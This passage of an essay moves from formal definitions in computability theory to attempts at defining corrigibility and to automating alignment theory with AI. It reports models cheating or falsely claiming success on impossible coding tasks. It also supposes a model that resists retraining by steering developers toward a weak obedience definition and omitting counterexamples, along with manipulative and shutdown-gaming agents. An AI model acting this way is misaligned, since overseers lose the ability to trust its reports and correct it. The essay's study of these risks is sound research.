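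Kreisel applied the method to logical validity. In Smith's version, I is the idea that an argument is valid because of its form, meaning that its conclusion is true if its premises are, whatever exists and whatever its names and predicates stand for. S is having a proof by the standard rules of first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". N is having no counterexample about the natural numbers.

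For example, take the argument "Some whales are grey and some whales are fast, so some whales are both." If "whale" means "number", "grey" means "even" and "fast" means "odd", the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The three steps are then as follows:

1. If an argument has a proof, it is valid, because each rule leads from truths to truths whatever the words mean.
2. If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample about numbers, because validity rules out counterexamples of every kind.
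3. If an argument has no counterexample about numbers, it has a proof. This follows from the usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem.

Smith's third step needs a language without a fixed symbol for identity. Otherwise the sentence "there are at least two things" would be true under every interpretation over the natural numbers, although logic alone can't prove it.

In Kreisel's own version, N is truth in every structure that is a set. Some structures, such as the universe of all sets, are too large to be sets, so a sentence might be true in every set-sized structure and false in a larger one. The squeezing argument rules this out for first-order logic. Most commentators take Kreisel's informal concept to be truth in structures of any size. Dean and Kurokawa are dissatisfied with this reading, because mathematicians reasoned about validity long before anyone distinguished sets from larger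 collections.

The method also needs an informal concept that is already fairly sharp. Smith gives the example "The cup contains some water, so it contains some H₂O molecules." On a common view, the premise can't be true without the conclusion, but the argument's form doesn't guarantee this. Everyday ideas of validity don't settle whether this argument is valid, or whether everything follows from a contradiction. Someone has to decide such questions before making a squeezing argument. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* concludes that squeezing arguments don't single out one informal notion of validity.

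In a mailing-list post, *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, Chow (2016) adds that only part of a squeezing argument is mathematical. A theorem can show that the formal concepts S and N coincide, but someone still has to affirm that the informal concept lies between them. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, Smith (2010) defends an informal proof of Church's thesis, a position he calls very much a minority view.

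### Axioms for computation

Dershowitz and Gurevich take another route, which Gödel had suggested. They state four postulates about algorithms and prove that any function on the natural numbers that satisfies them is recursive:

- An algorithm moves through a sequence of separate states, and each state determines the next.
- Each state is a mathematical structure, and it makes no difference what its elements are called.
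- A fixed, finite description governs every step, so no step involves searching an unlimited part of the state.
- The algorithm starts with only undeniably computable operations, such as basic arithmetic.

Without the last postulate, an algorithm could start with a built-in answer to the halting problem. The postulates allow grids, graphs and other structures as states, so they avoid the doubt about paper and tape. They don't cover interactive or distributed algorithms, which Dershowitz and Gurevich say need more postulates.

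The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a proof of this kind convinces only people who accept that the axioms describe effective calculation, which is itself an unproved thesis of the same sort. It also notes that the theorem isn't quite Church's thesis, since it never mentions effective calculability. Dershowitz and Gurevich partly agree, saying their work "focuses attention on the axioms". That is still progress, because anyone who believes in a non-recursive effective function now has to reject at least one of four short axioms.

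Saul Kripke's argument for the Church–Turing thesis also depends on an informal claim, that first-order logic can express every mathematical argument. He treats a computation as a deduction from its instructions. Given the claim about first-order logic, the thesis then follows from Gödel's completeness theorem and Turing's proof that a machine can find every first-order proof.

### Six tests

Computability suggests six tests that researchers can apply to other definitions:

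- **It isn't empty.** A definition should exclude something. Turing's does, because there are more functions than Turing machines.
- **It gives the right verdict on clear cases.** Turing showed that machines can generate the digits of π and e, among many other familiar numbers. The primitive recursive functions failed this test.
- **It survives redescription.** The same functions are computable in binary and in decimal notation. The notation that reveals which machines stop changes the result, so people also have to decide which redescriptions are fair.
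- **Independent definitions agree.** This is stronger evidence if the definitions start from different ideas, since they are then less likely to share a mistake.
- **It can be squeezed.** This gives the most certainty, but it requires a clear sufficient condition, a clear necessary condition, and a theorem that joins them.
- **It predicts something observable.** The Church–Turing thesis predicts that a Turing machine can reproduce the results of any new effective method. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no seriously proposed counterexample.

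The table applies these tests to the definitions from the earlier sections, with three from logic for comparison.

| Definition | Test | Who found this, and how | What happened to the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive recursive functions as all computable functions | Failed on a clear case | Ackermann, by describing a counterexample | Wider definitions replaced it |
| Turing computability | Passed on clear cases, fair redescriptions and independent definitions | Turing, Church, Kleene and others, by proof | It became standard |
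| First-order validity | Passed by squeezing | Kreisel, using Gödel's theorem | It is still standard |
| Li's aligned preferences | Failed: the safety clause is empty, and an indifferent agent counts as aligned | Anyone can find this by checking the clauses for that agent | It needs new clauses |
| Utility indifference as a cure for manipulation | Failed on a clear case: the agent builds an arm to press its own button | Soares and colleagues, by example | They called the problem wide open |
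| Deference in the off-switch game | Failed on a clear case: a robot with a programming error ignores the human | Carey, by example | The theorem stands, but Carey and Everitt later defined obedience directly |
| Nayebi's functional off switch | Failed: empty, since a switch with cut wires still counts | Anyone can find this by reading the definition | Nayebi repaired it in the next version |
| Harms's measure of corrigibility | Failed on a clear case: ruin scores highest | Harms, in a toy problem | Harms withdrew it |
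| POWER | Passed on several clear cases, disputed on redescription: keeping a log can equalise POWER | A critic, by example | Turner kept it and disputed the objection |
| Usefulness in gridworlds | Measurable, but disputed on a clear case: 1 coin can score as well as 100 | Thorstad, by example | The dispute continues |
| Pareto optimality as a merit of AIXI | Failed: empty, since every policy has it | Leike and Hutter, by proof | It no longer counts in AIXI's favour |
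| Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence | Failed on redescription: scores depend on the universal machine | Leike and Hutter, by proof | Nobody has found an accepted way to choose the machine |
| Logical induction | Passed on older requirements, but permits nonsense for any finite time | Garrabrant and colleagues, by proof | It survives with stated limits |
| Natural latents | Two versions agree up to a constant factor, but the result depends on how people divide the observations | Lorell, by a Lean proof, for the agreement | Wentworth and Lorell still use it |

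### Clear examples and imagined systems

People found most of the failures by working out a small example in full. Even simple examples can take a long time to find. Harms found his after 17 months, and the proof that Pareto optimality is an empty property came 13 years after Hutter's theorem about it.

Turing had plenty of examples because many thousands of people in the 1930s calculated by rote for a living, and anyone who had learned long division knew what the work was like. Garrabrant and colleagues could likewise test logical induction against requirements that were decades old. The clear cases for corrigibility, however, are mostly stories about imagined agents. Often the same people write the stories and the definition, so they are likely to overlook the same possibilities in both, as Harms did with Queen Alice's servants.

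But a lack of real systems doesn't explain every failure. Off switches exist, and everyone knows what happens when someone cuts the wires.

The range of cases a definition must cover is also less certain for agents than for Church's thesis. Smith describes the thesis as a claim about reference, not sense, because its two descriptions must pick out the same functions but need not mean the same thing. Everyone knows which functions are in question. By contrast, two definitions of corrigibility could agree about every agent trained so far and still disagree about one that nobody has built.

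Errors in a definition can also matter more when an agent maximises the defined quantity. An agent that maximises a flawed measure of corrigibility will seek out the case the measure gets most wrong if that case scores highest. Nothing similar steers mathematicians towards the functions that a definition of computability might misclassify. A few clear successes are therefore weaker evidence for a definition used as a target than for one used only to classify.

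Definitions in agent foundations rarely agree, and those that do aren't very independent. Carey and Everitt proved that obedience and vigilance are equivalent to non-obstruction, but both sides depend on an account of human utility. The two versions of a natural latent share a mediation condition. A mistake in a shared part would affect both definitions, which is the kind of systematic error Kreisel worried about.

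No definition of corrigibility has been justified by a squeezing argument. Shutting down when asked is clearly necessary, at least for Soares and colleagues' version of the concept. A clearly sufficient condition is harder to find, because several proposed conditions allow agents that obey every request but manipulate the people making those requests.

### Concepts with more than one meaning

All six tests seem to assume that there is one concept to capture. Corrigibility and power may not be single concepts, in which case several definitions of each could be adequate for different purposes.

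Shapiro says a word has "open texture" when its established use leaves some new cases undecided. Mathematics has many such concepts, and one of his examples is "polyhedron". Leonhard Euler noticed that the number of vertices of a polyhedron, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Earlier usage did not settle whether the frame was a polyhedron. Some mathematicians restricted the theorem to exclude it, and others looked for a more general theorem that covered both shapes. Shapiro considers both approaches fruitful.

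He argues that even "computable" was open in this way in the 1930s. It wasn't clear whether a function counted as computable if calculating it would take more particles than the universe contains, or how to treat a function that has no value for some inputs. The modern definition allows a method for computing such a function to run forever on those inputs, but Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley think the method should report that there is no value. Shapiro defends the modern definition because it proved fruitful, not because it was what everyone had meant.

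Sometimes the principles behind a concept conflict. People used to accept both that a whole is larger than its part and that two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, yet pairing each whole number with its double leaves no number in either collection unpaired. Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle, but Paolo Mancosu has shown that a consistent, though less elegant, theory can keep the part-whole principle instead.

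Randomness is a closer parallel, because mathematicians have tried to find a counterpart to the Church–Turing thesis for it. The best-known definition of a random infinite sequence, Martin-Löf randomness, has several equivalent forms. But other definitions form a hierarchy, and some of them are not equivalent (Vermeeren 2013, *Notions and applications of algorithmic randomness*). *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016) proposes judging these definitions by whether they capture a notion of typicality, which comes from theorems about what is true "almost everywhere". It argues that we shouldn't judge them by an intuitive conception of randomness at all.

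The objection applies to several disputes about agents. Soares and colleagues' agent should obey anyone who presses the button, while the robot in the off-switch game should ignore a toddler. "Power" can mean the ability to achieve many possible goals, as in POWER, or the influence of a person's values on what happens, as in Harms's formula. A definition of one kind of power can't be wrong just because it differs from a definition of the other.

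Researchers can still apply the tests once they say which version of the concept they mean, much as Smith requires people to sharpen "valid" before applying a squeezing argument to it. An agent that triggers its own shutdown to prevent a disaster is then a counterexample to Thornley's requirement but not to Thorstad's. Some failures don't depend on which version is chosen. No reasonable version of corrigibility gives its highest score to an agent that ruins the world or counts an off switch with cut wires as working.

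## What AI-generated proofs add and do not add

Most of the tests in the previous section need a proof or a worked example, and AI systems can now produce both much faster than people. Several new organisations hope to use this to speed up theoretical research on AI alignment.

### The case for automating theory

One of them is Resolution, a nonprofit originally called Sequent. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded it in 2026. The funder Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, $52 million of which depends on its hiring and its need for computing power.

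Anyone who automates research needs a way to tell real progress from apparent progress. Resolution argues that theory provides better filters than experiments alone, and that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told 80,000 Hours that theory may also be easier to automate. Models do best at tasks where a machine can verify success, such as proving theorems.

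Irving wants people to "play in definition space" while AI systems suggest conjectures, prove or refute them, and run numerical experiments. He thinks the core concepts of alignment still have gaps mainly because few people have tried to fill them, so good definitions may not require deep mathematics. He would like, for example, a simple mathematical model of an AI that combines fast calculation with rules of thumb. Harms's measure of corrigibility gives Irving's view mixed support, since few people had checked the formula, but even Harms was slow to find the flaw.

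The first tools Resolution describes are mundane, such as prompts for coding agents and software that lets one model check its work against a model from another family. Resolution plans to alternate between theory and experiments so that each can catch errors the other misses. It wants guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about training, rather than a proof that neural networks are safe, and it aims to bring real training closer to those assumptions. It concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the best researchers' level of judgement for doing so. When it announced the grant, Resolution said it still had to demonstrate success with partly automated theory.

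The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), founded by the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, has similar plans. The founders intend to use AI agents to stress-test definitions as well as to write and check proofs. They are following the example of cryptography, where people patched codes after each break until researchers defined security precisely and built systems that met the definitions under explicit assumptions. RESI expects definitions and constructions to shape each other. Designing a protocol can show researchers which concept they need, and a proof that no system can meet a definition can lead them to revise it. The comparison is encouraging, but cryptographers' inventions have also survived decades of attempts to break them, and researchers can't yet test a definition of safe superintelligence on an actual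 superintelligence.

### Objections to automating conceptual research

Two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, are also among the sceptics. A few months before the grant, they and two colleagues published the most detailed argument against relying on automated alignment research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, but deciding what a result implies about an AI that doesn't exist yet is a fuzzy one, and people's judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong.

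Other sciences have the same problem but can usually recover from it. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance thought to carry light, until experiments and the theory of relativity led them to abandon it. An overconfident safety assessment, however, might lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Irving similarly argues that a developer who makes a mistake in capabilities research can notice that the model is weak and try again, but may get no second attempt after a mistake about alignment.

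In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to take over running experiments first. He thinks conceptual research, which for him includes choosing what to measure, is harder to automate because it lacks a "verifiable signal" of progress. He adds that anyone who automated it well would have come close to solving alignment.

Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, arguing that companies have commercial reasons to make AI good at conceptual thinking because ordinary science needs it too. He accepts that someone still has to interpret test results, for instance by noticing that one measurement captures the intended quantity better than another.

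Experiments so far have mostly covered work with measurable results. Anthropic had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, and people had already decided what counted as a failure. Anthropic reports that the agents' methods did better than ideas from 28 researchers, each with a relevant paper and at least a year's experience in AI safety. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that such results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

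### What a model can do with a fixed definition

In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) gave an AI model a definition of head complexity and asked it to develop a theory. They defined the head complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of attention heads a simple one-layer network needs to compute it. Attention heads are the components of a language model that combine information from different positions in a text.

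The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the definition and general advice about research, but no expected results and no access to the web. It produced several theorems in about nine and a half hours without further human input. One theorem covers functions that depend only on how many of their inputs are 1. It shows that the number of heads needed is exactly the number of times the function's output changes as that count rises from zero. For example, a function that checks whether three inputs contain an odd number of 1s outputs no, yes, no and yes for counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The output changes three times, so the network needs three heads. The researchers then asked for the core results in Lean, which took the agent another 22 minutes.

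The agent had also proved that head complexity is never lower than an older measure called threshold degree. To learn whether the two can differ, the researchers gave another agent a one-line instruction to find a case where they do. It produced a function of 128 inputs in under seven minutes. Further requests reduced this to a function of ten inputs, with a threshold degree of 2 and a head complexity of at least 3. Anyone can check this example, which shows that the two measures are distinct.

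The main run had long stalls, and the agent repeated a wrong explanation before correcting it. Neither problem affects the theorems, because Lean's kernel checked the final proofs. Formal checking also helped work on natural latents, where the earlier proof had misled its authors and a Lean proof settled the conjecture. Mistakes in derivations can still waste time, but checking the final proof in Lean can keep them out of the result.

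People put considerable effort into stating the problem precisely, chose which theorems to keep, and had a Lean expert compare each formal statement with the intended one. Their definition also described a kind of network that engineers had already specified, which left little room to argue about what an attention head is, whereas no engineer has written a specification of obedience. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that their results concern a one-layer model and may not transfer to large trained ones.

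### Sixteen agents and a definition of obedience

Suppose researchers want to test a simple definition of an obedient agent as one that shuts down whenever the human requests it. A theorem like Carey and Everitt's combines this definition with vigilance (the human requests shutdown whenever continuing looks worse) and caution (shutdown is worth at least 0) to show that the agent's behaviour is worth at least 0 on average.

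An AI can drop each assumption in turn and look for either a proof that doesn't need it or a counterexample. Here, a plan that is certain to be worth −4 provides all the counterexamples:

- If the agent isn't obedient, the human requests shutdown and the agent carries on anyway.
- If the human isn't vigilant, nobody requests shutdown.
- If shutdown is worth −10, the human sensibly lets the plan go ahead.

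The result is −4 each time, so the theorem needs all its assumptions. If one had been unnecessary, the researchers would have learned that the theorem wasn't really about that property.

The AI can then search for absurd consequences by listing every agent that meets the definition in a small model. Suppose a plan is worth 10 or −4 with equal probability, shutdown is worth 0, and only the agent can see which plan it has. The agent may show the human what it sees or keep quiet. The human knows which plans the agent would show, and requests shutdown exactly when the plan looks worse than shutdown. Four yes-or-no settings describe the agent: whether it shows a good plan, whether it shows a bad plan, whether it obeys a shutdown request when the plan is good, and whether it obeys one when the plan is bad. That makes 16 possible agents, few enough for Lean to check one by one.

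The human can always work out whether a plan is good or bad unless the agent hides both kinds. For instance, if the agent shows only good plans, the human can infer that a hidden plan is bad.

| Plans the agent shows | When the human requests shutdown | Number of agents | Number that are obedient | Average value if obedient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad or both | When the plan is bad | 12 | 6 | 5 |
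| Neither | Never | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Ten of the 16 agents meet the definition of obedience. One of the ten hides every plan and would ignore any request, but it qualifies because the human expects a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 and so never makes a request.

A rival definition, counterfactual obedience, excludes this agent. It requires that in every situation the agent would shut down if asked, whether or not the human ever asks. Only four of the 16 agents meet this definition, so it is distinct from the original, which can be called actual obedience. All four also meet the original definition.

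The AI can then look for conditions under which the two definitions agree. One such condition is that the human has a nonzero chance of requesting shutdown in every situation, perhaps by pressing the button accidentally. An agent that would disobey in some situation then has a chance of actually disobeying, and the same four agents meet both definitions.

The theorem about average value holds for either definition, because only requests that someone makes can affect the outcome. It therefore gives no reason to prefer counterfactual obedience.

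In a larger model, the AI couldn't list every agent, and most true consequences of a definition would be uninteresting, so it would have to select which agents and consequences to report. Asking for the agent that scores highest on a proposed measure is often a good start, and would have exposed the fault in Harms's formula.

### What people still have to decide

Lean can verify that the agent that ignores every request meets the definition of actual obedience, but not that this is absurd. People need a shutdown button most when their other expectations have failed, including their expectations about when they will press it, so it is a weak defence of the definition to say that the agent never disobeys anybody. Carey made a similar point about the off-switch game. This argument is about what shutdown buttons are for, and it doesn't follow from either definition.

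People also have to choose which concept to define. One of the four agents with counterfactual obedience still hides every plan, which lowers the average value from 5 to 3. Researchers could count this as a failure of obedience and strengthen the definition, or call it dishonesty and leave it to a separate definition. Either choice could be reasonable, and an AI could work out the consequences of both.

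A proof also doesn't show whether the model resembles anything real. The human in the example knows exactly what the agent would show and never misjudges a plan. An AI could prove what happens when the human makes mistakes at a given rate, but only observation can show how people respond to a machine that tells them nothing. Resolution accepts this limit. It expects its theories to describe toy models, so another experiment could still add confidence even after a formal proof.

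### Costs of cheap theorems

When proving a theorem took months, having many theorems about a definition was weak evidence for it, because few people would spend that long on a definition they thought was poor. If a proof takes an afternoon, most of that evidence disappears. An AI could prove a hundred correct theorems about actual obedience, and these might look like support for the definition even though all of them would apply to the agent that ignores every request.

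Bowkis and colleagues worry that the volume of AI-generated work will put reviewers under pressure to read more papers, so they will catch fewer mistakes. If an AI proposes a flawed measure of alignment, the flaw spreads to all later research that tries to improve systems by that measure.

Some proofs will have no readers. Lorell considered his natural latents proof unfit for people to read, and its correctness didn't depend on anyone reading it. But a person who struggles with a proof sometimes discovers that the definition is at fault. Anyone who had tried to prove the converse of Li's utility theorem would have run into the faulty continuity axiom. An AI that finds a way around an awkward definition may leave no sign that the definition was awkward. It helps that Viswanathan and colleagues' agent kept a register of the approaches it tried and why it dropped them, but its log contains 949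 tool calls, and the researchers say that runs of this length are hard to inspect.

Making proofs easier to produce could also affect which definitions researchers adopt. An automated system can reward an AI for finishing a proof but not for choosing an adequate definition. An AI rewarded for proving that agents are obedient would earn more by using actual obedience, which ten of the 16 agents have, than counterfactual obedience, which only four have. Human researchers have similar incentives because journals publish theorems.

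Choosing a definition partly for its theorems can be reasonable. Carnap counted fruitfulness as a merit, and RESI predicts that constructions will suggest better concepts. The danger comes when nobody tests the new definition on cases that played no part in choosing it.

### AI as a judge of definitions

AI might learn to do this testing as well. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) expects AI to be at least as creative as the most creative living mathematicians "pretty soon". Resolution argues that anyone who believes in human-level AI must also believe that machines can acquire a researcher's judgement, and nothing in the cases above shows that they can't.

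An AI's objections to a definition are easier to use than its approval. If it objects that actual obedience allows an agent to ignore every request, a reader can check that agent against the definition and decide whether the problem matters, without trusting the AI. If the AI reports no problems, the reader learns something only if the AI usually finds problems where they exist.

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. An AI's approval of a definition is mostly evidence of the second kind, so how much weight it deserves depends on the AI's track record. Bowkis and colleagues suggest building such records from research projects completed too recently for the model to have learned the results. Harms's formula would be a good test for a model that hadn't read his retraction. The test should also include sound definitions, because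 a model that objects to every definition would reject Harms's formula too.

Some definitions may be impossible to repair, and a model asked to repair one might cheat or falsely claim to have succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases by default and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29%. These are older models, and results from coding may not carry over to philosophy.

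Setting one AI to argue against another may not expose a bad definition. Irving describes experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, because neither side could find the error. He says this problem still has no good solution. A long defence of a bad definition could succeed in the same way if the opposing AI suspected a counterexample but couldn't produce one.

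If AI and human judges agree that a definition is adequate, that is evidence for it, and stronger evidence if the AI has a good record. But the judges could all be wrong, so their agreement doesn't settle whether the definition is adequate in the way that the rules of Lean's kernel settle whether a conclusion follows. AI systems learn from human writing and approval, so they may share our blind spots. A model trained to predict what the readers of Harms's formula would approve might have missed its flaw, as those readers apparently did.

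Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of ten judges has a 30% chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. If they all miss the same faults, the chance is still 30%. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about ten papers that share a hidden assumption. Resolution plans to check one model against a model from another family, which should reduce the overlap, but different families are still trained on much of the same text.

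The judges' agreement is even weaker evidence that a definition is adequate if an AI wrote the definition and was trained to win their approval. Irving compares this kind of training to teaching a Go program by having it play one fixed, weak opponent. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong player. Definitions written to satisfy particular judges could likewise contain the faults those judges overlook.

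The judge may also have a stake in the outcome. A developer might use a definition of obedience to decide whether to release a model or retrain it, and ask the same model whether the definition is adequate. A model that would ignore shutdown requests and wanted to avoid retraining would benefit if the developer adopted actual obedience as the definition, since it would count as obedient as long as nobody made a request. Bowkis and colleagues deliberately leave sabotage out of their argument and still expect serious undetected errors, so a judge with something to gain would make matters worse. Without saying anything false, it could leave out the one counterexample that mattered, and its report would look the same as one from an honest judge that had found nothing. Any counterexamples it did offer would still be useful, because people could check them.
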